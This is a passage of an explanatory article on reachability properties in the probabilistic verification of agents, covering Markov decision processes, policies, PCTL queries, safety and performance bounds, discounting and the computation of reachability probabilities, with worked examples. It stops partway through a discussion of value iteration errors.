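# Reachability properties in the probabilistic verification of agents

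## What does it mean for an agent to reach a state?

A reachability property concerns the probability that a system ever enters a given set of states. For a delivery robot, the set might contain every state in which the robot has hit a wall, or every state in which the parcel is at the right door. The calculation is the same for both, though the robot's owner wants the first probability to be low and the second to be high. In probabilistic verification, a program called a model checker computes this probability from a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings. The calculation covers every run the model permits, including runs too rare to turn up in a test.

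Reachability questions are among the simplest to ask about such a model, and many other questions depend on them. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) shows how to turn a broad class of requirements on unending behaviour, such as "every waiting process eventually gets its turn", into reachability questions about a larger model.

Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard studied these models in the 1950s for optimisation problems in operations research, before they were used in verification. Model checking, which automatically checks a finite model against a formal requirement, appeared in 1981. According to Katoen, in *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape*, the first papers on checking probabilistic models followed soon after. They dealt only with whether a program meets its requirement with probability one. Hansson and Jonsson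 later devised a logic, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), for stating numerical bounds such as "the probability of ever reaching a crash is at most 0.01". In 1995 Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, showed how to compute the exact probability that a purely random program satisfies a requirement on its whole run. They also treated programs that contain open choices, and counted such a program as correct only if it meets the requirement with probability one whatever choices are made.

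### States, actions and transition probabilities

The standard model for an agent whose actions have uncertain effects is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a finite set of actions, with at least one available in each state. A state is a complete situation of the agent and its surroundings. A transition probability is the chance that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For each action available in a state, these probabilities sum to 1 over all possible next states.

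*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches the use of the model checker Storm with an MDP of Orchard, a children's board game. The players try to pick all the fruit from the trees before a raven arrives. Each round begins with a throw of a die. A fruit symbol lets the player pick that kind of fruit, a basket symbol lets them pick any kind, and a raven symbol moves the raven one step closer. A state consists of the fruit left on each tree, the raven's distance and the result of the current throw, if there is one. In a small version with two apples, two cherries and a raven two steps away, the die has four equally likely results, so the action of throwing it has four possible next states, each with a transition probability of 1/4. Picking an apple has a single next state, with probability 1.

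What happens next may depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it means the state must include anything that affects the future. Volk and colleagues leave out the contents of the basket and the number of players because neither affects who wins, but they have to keep the result of the die throw, which determines what the player may do. Each such detail multiplies the number of states. The small game has eight ways for some fruit to remain on the trees, two places for the raven and five conditions of the die (not yet thrown, or showing one of four results). These combine into 80 states of play, and ten finished positions bring the total to 90. The full game, with four trees of four fruits each, has about 22,500 states.

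A label names a feature that states can share. In the model of the small Orchard game, the label "PlayersWon" marks the two finished states in which the trees are empty and the raven has not arrived, and "RavenWon" marks the other eight finished states. Labels usually specify the target set, which contains the states whose reachability is being checked. For example, the question "Do the players win?" becomes "Does the run enter a state with the label PlayersWon?"

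A much smaller model is better for working by hand. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describe a system that has to carry out a task and can use either a safe or a risky procedure. One version of their model has four states, here under plain names:

| State | Available action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | go | Choice 1 |
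| Choice | safe | Success 0.3, Failure 0.1, Start 0.6 |
| Choice | risk | Success 0.5, Failure 0.5 |
| Success | finish | Success 1 |
| Failure | stop | Failure 1 |

The safe procedure usually returns the system to the start, where it can try again. The risky procedure leads immediately to success or failure. Both of these are absorbing states, meaning that the only action available in them leads back to the same state, so a run that enters one never leaves. Modellers add these loops so that every run goes on forever and they don't need separate mathematical rules for runs that stop.

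### Why the model alone gives no probabilities

A path is one possible history of the model, a sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. One finite path through the task model goes from the start to the choice, back to the start by "safe", to the choice again, and then to failure by "risk". One infinite path alternates "go" and "safe" and never finishes the task.

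The short path goes from the start to the choice, and then to failure through the action "risk". If the agent takes the risk, the last step has probability 0.5, as the table shows. But the MDP only gives probabilities for what follows an action, not for the action itself. The path therefore has probability 0 for an agent that never takes the risk and 0.5 for one that always does. In general, an MDP has no single probability of failure until we specify how the agent chooses its actions.

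A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a function that takes the finite path so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the last state of that path. A policy may therefore choose actions at random, and its choices may depend on the whole history. In one example from Forejt and colleagues, the system takes the risky action with probability 0.4 and the safe action with probability 0.6 on its first visit to the choice state, and always takes the safe action on later visits. Under this policy the short path to failure has probability (1 × 1) × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2. Each step contributes two factors, the policy's probability for the action and the model's probability for the next state.

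Forejt and colleagues note that the choices in an MDP can represent the behaviour of an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components act, or details the modeller has left open. When the MDP models an agent, the choices are mostly the agent's own actions, and the policy is its decision rule, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it.

Once a policy settles every choice, only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends on the current one alone, and it goes by the name of the induced Markov chain. If the policy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the chain can keep the states of the MDP. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions:

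P_σ(s, s′) = Σ_a σ(s)(a) · P(s, a, s′)

Here σ(s)(a) is the probability that the policy σ assigns to action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the transition probability from the MDP. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between "safe" and "risk" each time it reaches the choice. The induced chain then moves from the choice to success with probability 0.4, to failure with probability 0.3 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

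A policy with memory needs a larger chain, because it can select different actions in the same state at different times. In the general construction, each finite path becomes a state, which makes the chain infinite. If the policy depends on only a few facts about the past, such as whether this is the first visit to the choice state, a finite chain is enough. Each state of that chain pairs an original state with those facts.

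Markov chains can also describe processes without an agent. Katoen uses a procedure by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die by flipping a coin repeatedly. Each flip determines the next state in the chain, until the run reaches one of six final states. Rolling a two means reaching the state for two, which has probability 1/6 with a fair coin. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) replace the fair coin with two biased coins, flipped alternately, that come up heads with probability 2/5 and 7/10. The probability of rolling a two drops to 1/10, although the chain has the same states and arrows.

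### The event of reaching

Fix a policy and a target set T. The event "the agent reaches T" is the set of all infinite paths that contain a state of T somewhere:

reach(T) = { π : π(i) ∈ T for some i }

where π(i) is the state of the path π after i steps. It is not obvious that this set has a probability. A model can have uncountably many infinite paths, each with probability zero, and then adding them up one by one leads nowhere.

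Probability theory avoids this problem by starting from finite beginnings. All the infinite paths that share a given beginning form a cylinder set, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along that beginning. A standard theorem extends this assignment uniquely to every set built from cylinder sets by complements and countable unions. A path reaches T exactly when it has a finite beginning that ends in T, so the event reach(T) is the union of the cylinder sets of all finite paths that end in T. A finite model has only countably many finite paths, so this union is countable and the theorem gives reach(T) a probability.

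Calculating it requires some care about double counting, since a path can pass through T many times. Junges and colleagues keep only the finite paths that end in T without having visited T earlier. None of these is the beginning of another, so their cylinder sets do not overlap and the probabilities simply add up:

Pr(reach(T)) = Σ Pr(π), over all finite paths π that enter T for the first time at their last state

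Now let T contain only the success state, and let the agent always play safe. It can succeed on the first attempt, with probability 0.3. It can return to the start once and succeed on the second attempt, with probability 0.6 × 0.3, or return twice and succeed on the third, with 0.6² × 0.3, and so on without end. The sum is a geometric series:

0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. If x is the probability of success from the start, then x = 0.3 + 0.6x, because one attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and returns the agent to the start with probability 0.6. Solving for x gives 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Returning to the start only delays the outcome, so x is also the probability that an attempt succeeds given that it ends the run, which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1).

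If the agent always takes the risk, it gets only one attempt and succeeds with probability 0.5. So the procedure with the lower chance of success per attempt is more likely to succeed over the whole run, because most of its failed attempts only delay the agent.

### The best and the worst policy

Since each policy has its own reachability probability, an MDP has a whole range of them. The maximum reachability probability from a state is the least upper bound of these values over all policies, and the minimum is their greatest lower bound:

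Pr^max(reach(T)) = sup_σ Pr^σ(reach(T))

Pr^min(reach(T)) = inf_σ Pr^σ(reach(T))

A designer looks for a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a desired target. A guarantee that holds however the choices are resolved requires the minimum probability of reaching that target, or the maximum probability of reaching an unwanted one.

"All policies" is a very large class. It includes the agent that tosses a coin at each visit, which succeeds in the task model with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57. It also includes the agents that play safe for k attempts and then take the risk, for every number k. Such an agent succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.6^k, which is 0.5 for k = 0, 0.6 for k = 1 and 0.66 for k = 2, and approaches 0.75 but never reaches it. None of these policies does better than always playing safe or worse than always taking the risk.

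This is a general fact. In a finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy attains the maximum reachability probability, and some deterministic memoryless policy attains the minimum. Deterministic means that the policy involves no coin tosses. Baier and colleagues and Junges and colleagues both treat the result as classical. The intuition comes from the Markov property: on the fifth visit to a state the agent's prospects are the same as on the first, so an action that was best then is still best. A coin toss between two actions gives an average of their values, which cannot lie above the better one or below the worse. (A full proof also has to deal with policies that put off progress forever.)

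This result reduces the bounds above to a maximum and minimum over a finite list, because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. The task model has two such policies, since the agent faces a real choice in only one state, and they give a maximum probability of success of 0.75 and a minimum of 0.5. Listing every policy soon becomes impractical as models grow. Twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million policies, so model checkers use better algorithms.

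Baier and colleagues caution that the same does not hold for every property of paths. It fails, for example, when there is a deadline. With time for only one more attempt, "risk" succeeds with probability 0.5 and "safe" with probability 0.3, so the best action depends on the time left as well as the state.

The definition of maximum reachability probability also assumes that policies have access to the full state. The Monty Hall problem illustrates this. A contestant picks one of three doors, behind one of which is a car. The host opens another door, which hides a goat, and the contestant may keep the first door or switch. In the MDP, the first pick leads with probability 1/3 to a state in which the car is behind the chosen door and with probability 2/3 to states in which it is not. Always keeping the first door wins the car with probability 1/3, and always switching wins it with probability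 2/3. Yet the maximum probability of reaching a win is 1, because a policy can keep the door when the car is behind it and switch otherwise. A real contestant cannot do this without knowing where the car is. The maximum can therefore be well above what an agent with a partial view of the state can achieve.

### Three meanings of "can reach"

In everyday language, "the agent can reach failure" may mean that some path leads there, that the agent gets there with positive probability, or that it gets there with probability one. The original example by Forejt and colleagues, a slightly different version of the task model, shows the difference between these meanings. In it, the safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and returns to the start with probability 0.7, so it never fails. The risky procedure is unchanged, and from the failure state the system may stay there or reset to the start.

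In this version, a path to failure exists through "risk". Whether a path exists depends only on the model's transitions, not on the policy, so an agent that always plays safe still reaches failure with probability zero. A path to the target exists exactly when at least one policy reaches the target with positive probability, because any finite path has positive probability under a policy that follows it. A path in the MDP may therefore be irrelevant to someone assessing a particular agent. It matters if the path also exists in the Markov chain induced by that agent's policy.

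Reaching a state with probability one is a weaker claim than reaching it on every path. The same cautious agent reaches success with probability one, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0) = 1, but it never succeeds on the infinite path where every attempt leads back to the start. The chance of n returns in a row is 0.7^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so this path is possible but has probability zero. Baier and colleagues make the same point with a protocol that resends a message until it gets through, where each attempt works with probability 0.9. The message gets through within three attempts with probability 0.999 and eventually with probability one, although there is a run that loses it every time.

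In the four-state model in the table above, every policy has a positive probability of success, but no policy succeeds with probability one. This also depends on which actions the agent has. In another variant, Forejt and colleagues add an action "wait" that keeps the system in its starting state. Adding "wait" to the four-state model would lower the minimum probability of success from 0.5 to 0, because an agent that waits forever neither succeeds nor fails. The maximum would stay at 0.75.

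Deciding whether a probability is zero or one also takes less information than calculating a value in between. In a finite model, the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, so it will be correct even if the model assigns those transitions the wrong nonzero probabilities. Intermediate values depend on the transition probabilities too. Suppose the safe procedure failed with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, and returned to the start correspondingly more often. Success would still be possible but uncertain under both procedures, while the probability of success for the agent that always plays safe would rise from 0.75 to about 0.86.

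## Which reachability question should be asked about safety, and which about performance?

A reachability probability can be the maximum over all policies, the minimum, or the value under one particular policy. Which one matters depends on whether the target is a failure or a goal, and on who makes the choices that the model leaves open. Deadlines, forbidden states and costs lead to further versions of the question. The usual notation for all of them comes from PCTL.

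### How to read a query

A path formula in PCTL is true or false of a single run. For example, `F "failure"` is true of every run that eventually enters a state labelled "failure". The operator P turns a path formula into a statement about a state by bounding its probability, so `P<=0.3 [ F "failure" ]` is true in a state if runs that start there reach failure with probability at most 0.3. If a question mark replaces the bound, as in `P=? [ F "failure" ]`, the model checker returns the probability itself.

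The query `P=?` is enough for a Markov chain, and so for an agent with a known policy. For an MDP with open choices, the user has to specify `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?`. According to *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the widely used model checker PRISM, the bound in a threshold test on an MDP must hold "for all possible resolutions of nondeterminism", meaning under every policy. An upper bound therefore tests the maximum probability, and a lower bound tests the minimum. In the four-state task model, `P<=0.3 [ F "failure" ]` is false because taking the risk fails with probability 0.5, even though always playing safe fails with probability only 0.25.

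Two opposite-looking tests can therefore both be false. In the task model, `P>=0.7 [ F "success" ]` is false because the risky agent succeeds with probability 0.5, and `P<0.7 [ F "success" ]` is false because the cautious agent succeeds with probability 0.75. Forejt and colleagues use tests like the second to find out whether a suitable policy exists. If the test is false, at least one policy succeeds with probability 0.7 or more.

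PCTL also allows one probability statement inside another. One of their examples requires a system that has stopped working to reach, with probability 1, a state from which it has a better than 0.99 chance of staying operational for 100 time units. They warn that such formulas are easy to misread, because each probability operator P ranges over all policies separately.

### Who makes the choices?

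*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes two uses of an MDP. Verification checks that a property holds under every policy, which suits choices the environment makes. Synthesis looks for one policy that makes the property hold, which suits choices the designer can still make.

In an example from *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026), the environment makes the choices. A plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway from left to right. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 if it is going slowly and 0.75 if it is going fast, and nobody on the plane knows how the driver chooses between the two speeds. A sensor gives the vehicle's true position with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random one. After three steps, the readings have been "left of the runway", "on the runway" and "right of the runway". The maximum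 probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is then about 3.6%. If the vehicle always went fast, the probability would be only about 1.2%, so assuming a fast driver would underestimate the worst case by a factor of three.

If the designer makes the choices, the maximum probability of failure is a poor guide. It describes an agent that does its best to fail. The minimum shows how safe the agent could be, and any design can be compared with it. For a goal the two extremes change places. The task model gives these values:

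| Who makes the choices | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| The environment, in an unknown way | `Pmax=? [ F "failure" ]` = 0.5 | `Pmin=? [ F "success" ]` = 0.5 |
| The designer, who can still pick a policy | `Pmin=? [ F "failure" ]` = 0.25 | `Pmax=? [ F "success" ]` = 0.75 |
| A known policy, here a coin toss at each choice | `P=? [ F "failure" ]` ≈ 0.43 | `P=? [ F "success" ]` ≈ 0.57 |

Once an agent has a policy, only the last row describes that agent. Its value can differ widely from those in the other rows, even if the policy is optimal for a different objective. In the full Orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that a policy that maximizes the probability of winning collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.7726, while a policy made for collecting cherries achieves 0.9121.

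Some models include choices by both the agent and an opponent. Taking a single maximum or minimum over an MDP assumes that one side makes all of these choices, which is either too pessimistic about the agent or too optimistic about the opponent. For these models, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use stochastic games, in which each player controls its own choices.

### Avoiding, arriving and paying

Safety requirements often take the form "the agent never enters an unsafe state". In the notation this is `G "safe"`, where G stands for "globally" and the formula is true of a run that stays in safe states forever. A run violates it exactly when it reaches an unsafe state, so no new method is necessary:

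Pr^min(always safe) = 1 − Pr^max(reach unsafe)

The policy least likely to stay safe is the one most likely to reach an unsafe state, so the minimum probability of staying safe is one minus the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state. The same holds with minimum and maximum swapped. In the task model, the probability of never failing is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75 under any policy.

A reach-avoid property requires an agent to reach a goal without entering a forbidden state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues model a robot on a small grid with one hazardous location, and ask for the highest probability of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard: `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U "goal" ]`. The exclamation mark means "not" and U means "until". A model checker reduces this to plain reachability by making the hazard absorbing, which means that a robot that enters it can never leave. Every run that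 reaches the goal must then have avoided the hazard.

This property uses "until", written U, so a robot that stands still forever fails it even though it never touches the hazard. PRISM also has a "weak until", written W, that accepts such a run. An analyst who cares only about avoiding the hazard can use W, but a delivery company would want U because its robot must also reach the goal.

Neither property has a time limit. The step-bounded form `F<=10 "goal"` is true of a run that reaches the goal within ten steps. When the target is a failure state instead of a goal, the same form gives the probability of failure during a mission of a given length.

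Quantities that add up along a run, such as the number of steps to a goal, need a separate query. They are called rewards, written R. If each step has a reward of 1, the query `Rmin=? [ F "goal" ]` returns the smallest expected number of steps to the goal. In the full Orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that the expected number of rounds until somebody wins is between 20.88 and 22.34, depending on how the players choose their fruit. These averages are finite because every game ends with probability one.

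In the task model, the expected number of steps to success is infinite under every policy. A run that fails never reaches success, so its cost, measured here in steps, is infinite by definition. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a run makes the average infinite. Forejt and colleagues explain that the minimum expected cost is infinite only if no policy reaches the goal with probability one, whereas the maximum is infinite if at least one policy has a positive chance of missing it.

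One remedy is to count the steps until the run either succeeds or fails. An agent that always plays safe takes 5 steps on average, since each attempt takes two steps and another attempt follows with probability 0.6. An agent that always takes the risk averages 2 steps. But the step count has to be read together with the success probability, because an agent that fails early also has a low count.

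### Why a deadline needs a clock

Adding a countdown to the state turns a reachability question with a deadline into one without. Each state s becomes several states (s, n), where n is the number of steps left. An action that led from s to s′ now leads from (s, n) to (s′, n − 1) with the same probability, and states with n = 0 are absorbing. The probability of success within ten steps in the old model equals the probability of ever reaching success in the new one, starting with n = 10. The new version of the task model has at most 4 × 11 = 44 states with a ten-step deadline and 4 × 1,001 = 4,004 with a 1,000-step deadline.

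The larger model, like any finite MDP, has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. But the larger model's states include the time left, so the same policy needs a clock in the original model.

In the task model, an attempt takes two steps, one to go from the start to the choice and one to carry out the chosen procedure. Let v_n be the best probability of success with n attempts left. With none left it is 0, and otherwise

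v_n = max(0.5, 0.3 + 0.6 · v_(n−1))

The first term is the value of "risk" and the second is the value of "safe", which may leave the agent with n − 1 further attempts. "Safe" is better whenever the remaining attempts are worth more than 1/3. Any remaining attempt is worth at least 0.5, because the agent could use it to choose "risk". So the best policy chooses "safe" until the last attempt and then chooses "risk".

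| Steps allowed | Always safe | Always risk | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.5 | 0.7176 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

An agent without a clock cannot fully make up for it by tossing coins. With four steps allowed, tossing the same biased coin at every visit achieves a probability of at most about 0.52, well short of 0.6. The clock helps less as the deadline gets later, and the agent doesn't need a clock if there is no deadline.

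An agent that only has to stay inside a safe region forever with probability one also does not need to track time. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) shows that if any policy meets this requirement from a given state, some policy that ignores time does too.

A countdown is one case of a more general method, which adds to the state whatever part of the history a rule refers to. Forejt and colleagues describe a controller that should issue a warning before it shuts a machine down, but skips the warning with probability 0.2. For the rule "warning before shutdown", the state also records whether a warning came first, a shutdown came first, or neither has happened yet. The maximum probability of reaching a state that records a violation is 0.2, so the rule holds with probability at least 0.8. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli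 (2026) use both additions in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents learn in a model whose states contain the situation, the progress towards each agent's requirement and the elapsed time.

### Why maximizing discounted reward is a different aim

Many agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find behavior that collects reward. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the target, the expected total reward equals the reachability probability. But training usually maximizes discounted reward, where a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the run stops before the agent can collect any more reward, so the agent has a reason to reach the target sooner.

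The task model shows how much this can matter. The figures here are an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that success brings a reward of 1 and there is no deadline. At the choice state, "risk" is worth 0.5. Always playing safe is worth v = 0.3 + 0.6γ²v, since a return to the choice takes two steps, and therefore

v = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6γ²)

Both values leave out the discount on the final step into success, which is the same for both procedures. Playing safe is better only if v exceeds 0.5, which requires γ² > 2/3, or γ above about 0.816. With γ = 0.8, safe play is worth about 0.487, so an agent that maximizes discounted reward takes the risk and fails half the time, although a failure probability of 25% is achievable.

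A penalty for failure would reverse this choice. With a penalty of 1, the risky procedure has value 0 and the safe one has a positive value at every discount factor. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and the resulting value is no longer a probability, so it can't be compared with a safety limit.

*DeepLTL* (2024) gives a similar example for tasks in which the agent must visit a desired state infinitely often. One action guarantees this, and another achieves it with probability 0.99 but otherwise leads to a dead end. Maximizing ordinary discounted reward selects the second action. Voloshin and colleagues' alternative, eventual discounting, applies the discount only at each visit to a desired state, so delays between visits don't reduce the reward. Maximizing reward under this scheme selects the first action.

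The distortion that discounting introduces into the aim depends on how runs end. Adalat and colleagues show that discounting is harmless if every run lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end, because every policy's value shrinks by the same factor γ^H. If runs stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, earlier success counts for more, and the discounted value lies between γ^H times the success probability and the success probability. With H = 100 and γ = 0.99, the lower limit is about 37% of the true probability. Keeping the difference below 0.01 for every policy would require a discount factor of about 0.9999, or no discounting, which is possible when runs have a limited length.

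Discounting can also be deliberate. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's reasoning as a run in which each piece of text is a step and a correct answer is the goal. They prove that for a finite set of policies and a limited number of steps, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the policies with the highest success probability and, among these, the ones with the shortest successful runs. Discounted training shortened the models' reasoning on mathematics problems and kept accuracy level with undiscounted training. However, how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the task. A factor of 0.82 is enough in the four-state model, but a task with a smaller gap between its best policies may need one much nearer to 1.

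### Conditions and comparisons

Sometimes an analyst already knows something about the run. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, give the example of a traveller who wants to know the chance of reaching the airport in time, given that the buses are at least ten minutes late. The runway calculation above is also of this type, since it takes the three sensor readings as given. For a fixed policy, the conditional probability of reaching a goal G given that the run reaches the evidence E is

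Pr(reach G | reach E) = Pr(reach G and reach E) / Pr(reach E)

In the full Orchard game, the best chance of winning is 0.63. Volk and colleagues report that this chance falls to 0.32 given that the raven at some point gets within one step of the orchard.

In an MDP it is wrong to maximize the numerator and denominator of this fraction separately, because the two maxima may belong to different policies. A policy can also raise the conditional probability by changing how often the condition holds. Gürtler and Kaminski illustrate this with a small program. Half of the time it always meets the condition and succeeds with probability 0.75. In the other half there is a choice between two options. The first meets the condition half the time and then succeeds half the time. For the second, both probabilities are 1/20. The second option rarely succeeds, yet choosing it raises the overall conditional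 probability of success from 0.67 to 0.72, because most of its runs violate the condition and are excluded from the calculation. A safety figure that counts only the runs that meet some condition can make an agent look safer than it is in the same way, so it helps to check how often the agent meets the condition.

Other questions compare two reachability probabilities. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) apply such a comparison to an old method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin. The method tosses the coin twice, takes the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. They let the bias vary arbitrarily between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. The two outcomes are then no longer exactly equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more than 0.05. The same technique can test whether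 a failure probability is nearly the same under every policy, or whether it is always at least 0.1 higher from one starting state than from another.

### Holding safety and performance together

An agent that never attempts its task meets any limit on failure, so a safety requirement usually needs a performance requirement beside it. A design may not be able to achieve both the minimum probability of failure and the maximum probability of success, because they can require different policies. In the task model, always playing safe achieves both if there is no deadline, but no policy achieves both within a limit of ten steps. Playing safe all five times then gives the minimum probability of failure, 0.231. The maximum probability of success, 0.718, requires taking the risk on the last attempt, which raises the probability of failure to 0.282.

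A multi-objective query applies several requirements to the same policy. PRISM offers three versions. An achievability query determines whether some policy meets all the stated bounds. A numerical query optimizes one quantity subject to bounds on the others, for example

`multi(Pmax=? [ F<=10 "success" ], P<=0.25 [ F<=10 "failure" ])`

A Pareto query leaves all the quantities open and returns the combinations in which none can improve without making another worse.

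The numerical query above can be worked out by hand. An agent that plays safe reaches its fifth and last attempt with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Taking the risk on that attempt instead adds 0.026 to the probability of success and 0.052 to the probability of failure, so each additional percentage point of success comes with two more points of failure. The limit of 0.25 allows only 0.019 more failure than the minimum, so the agent can take the risk in 37.5% of the cases that reach the fifth attempt. Its probability of success is then about 0.701. A deterministic policy within the same limit achieves only 0.692, so unlike a single reachability query, this one requires the agent to choose at random.

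For larger models, Forejt and colleagues solve such queries with linear inequalities. The unknowns are how many times the agent is expected to take each action in each state. For every state, the expected number of arrivals must equal the expected number of departures, and each bound on a probability adds one more inequality. The solution also gives the policy, which takes each action in a state with probability proportional to its expected count.

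A positive answer shows only that a suitable policy exists. If the agent already has a policy, the analyst can compute the probabilities of success and failure in the induced Markov chain and compare each with its bound. Separate tests are also enough when the environment makes the choices. If every policy keeps the probability of failure below its bound, and every policy keeps the probability of success above its bound, then every policy meets both bounds.

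## How are reachability probabilities computed, and when can the number be trusted?

The probabilities for the four-state task model came from one short equation. A model with a million states leads to about a million equations, which a model checker has to solve numerically. The checker first searches the model's transitions for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, then computes the remaining values. For years the most common numerical method could stop far from the right answer without warning. Newer methods return lower and upper bounds on the probability, and some also produce a proof that a separate program can check.

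### Finding the certain cases

The model checker finds states with probability 0 by searching backwards from the target. For maximum reachability, it starts with the set of target states and adds every state with at least one action that could lead into the set in one step. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. No policy can reach the target from the states left out, so their maximum probability is 0. In the task model, with success as the target, the search adds the choice state, then the start state, and leaves out the failure state.

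For minimum reachability, a state joins the set only if each of its actions may lead into the set. If one action never does, a policy can avoid the target by choosing it. In the task model, both searches give the same result because both procedures can succeed. The results differ if the agent can also wait at the start, because the start then stays outside the set for minimum reachability.

States with a maximum probability of 1 are harder to find. From such a state, the agent needs an action that cannot lead to a state with a lower maximum, and it must also make progress towards the target. Forejt and colleagues give an algorithm with two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set of candidates, which starts with all states. The inner loop rebuilds this set backwards from the target, using only actions whose possible next states are all candidates. In the task model, the first round removes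 the failure state. In the second round, the choice state drops out because both procedures can now lead outside the set, and the start state drops out with it. Only the success state has a maximum probability of 1.

The searches use no arithmetic on probabilities, so they make no rounding errors. They also leave fewer states for the numerical stage.

### One equation for each state

The remaining values satisfy the Bellman equations. For maximum reachability of a target set T, they are

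x(s) = 1, if s is in T

x(s) = 0, if no policy can reach T from s

x(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), for every other state s

The last line averages the values of the possible next states for each action and takes the best average. For minimum reachability, "min" replaces "max", and the value is 0 wherever at least one policy can avoid the target for certain. In the task model the equations for the two undecided states are

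x_start = x_choice

x_choice = max(0.3 + 0.6 · x_start, 0.5)

The best action is "safe", and both values are 0.75. If "risk" were the best action, both values would be 0.5, but then "safe" would be worth 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is more.

Comparing cases like this is hopeless with a million states. One general method is linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to linear inequalities. Each action contributes one inequality, which requires the value of a state to be at least as high as the average that the action offers:

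minimize x_start + x_choice

subject to x_start ≥ x_choice, x_choice ≥ 0.3 + 0.6 · x_start and x_choice ≥ 0.5

Combining the first two inequalities gives x_choice ≥ 0.3 + 0.6 · x_choice, so x_choice is at least 0.75. The smallest permitted value is 0.75 for both states. For the minimum probability, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximizes the sum. The condition x_choice ≤ 0.5 then limits both values to 0.5.

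Policy iteration begins with any deterministic memoryless policy, computes the reachability probabilities in the induced Markov chain, and changes the action in every state where another action would do strictly better. Suppose the first policy always takes the risk. Its value is 0.5, and taking "safe" once before following this policy gives 0.6, so the algorithm switches to "safe". The new policy has value 0.75 and "risk" gives only 0.5, so the algorithm stops. It always stops because each new policy is better than the last and there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies.

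Value iteration is simpler and usually handles larger models. It sets the target states to 1 and all others to 0, then repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation. After n updates, each state's value is the best probability of reaching the target from that state within n steps. In the task model, these values match the best success probabilities already found for each deadline.

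The number of updates depends more on how long runs take to reach an outcome than on the number of states. In a comparison by Forejt and colleagues, a consensus protocol with 166,016 states took 70,681 updates and 369 seconds, while a wireless network model with almost ten times as many states took 825 updates and about two seconds. Gauss–Seidel iteration, a variant that uses each new value as soon as it is computed, halved the number of updates for the consensus protocol. Policy iteration tried only six policies on the same protocol but took about as long as Gauss–Seidel, because it had to evaluate each policy with a similar iterative method.

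### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true probabilities without necessarily reaching them, so it needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no value has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. Forejt and colleagues apply this rule to the task model with a tolerance of 0.001. The algorithm stops after 23 updates, when the largest change is about 0.0006, and gives a value of 0.74849 for the start state. The true value is 0.75, so the error is 0.00151, which exceeds the tolerance.

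The computed probability can change little from one step to the next and still be far from the true value. In the task model, each attempt closes 40% of the remaining gap, so the gap is 2.5 times the next change. If an attempt returned the agent to the start with probability 0.999 instead of 0.6, each attempt would close only 0.1% of the gap, which would then be 1,000 times the next change.

Published examples show much larger errors. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a small MDP whose maximum probability is also 0.75. With a tolerance of one millionth, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) reports tests on a 41-state MDP whose true value is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

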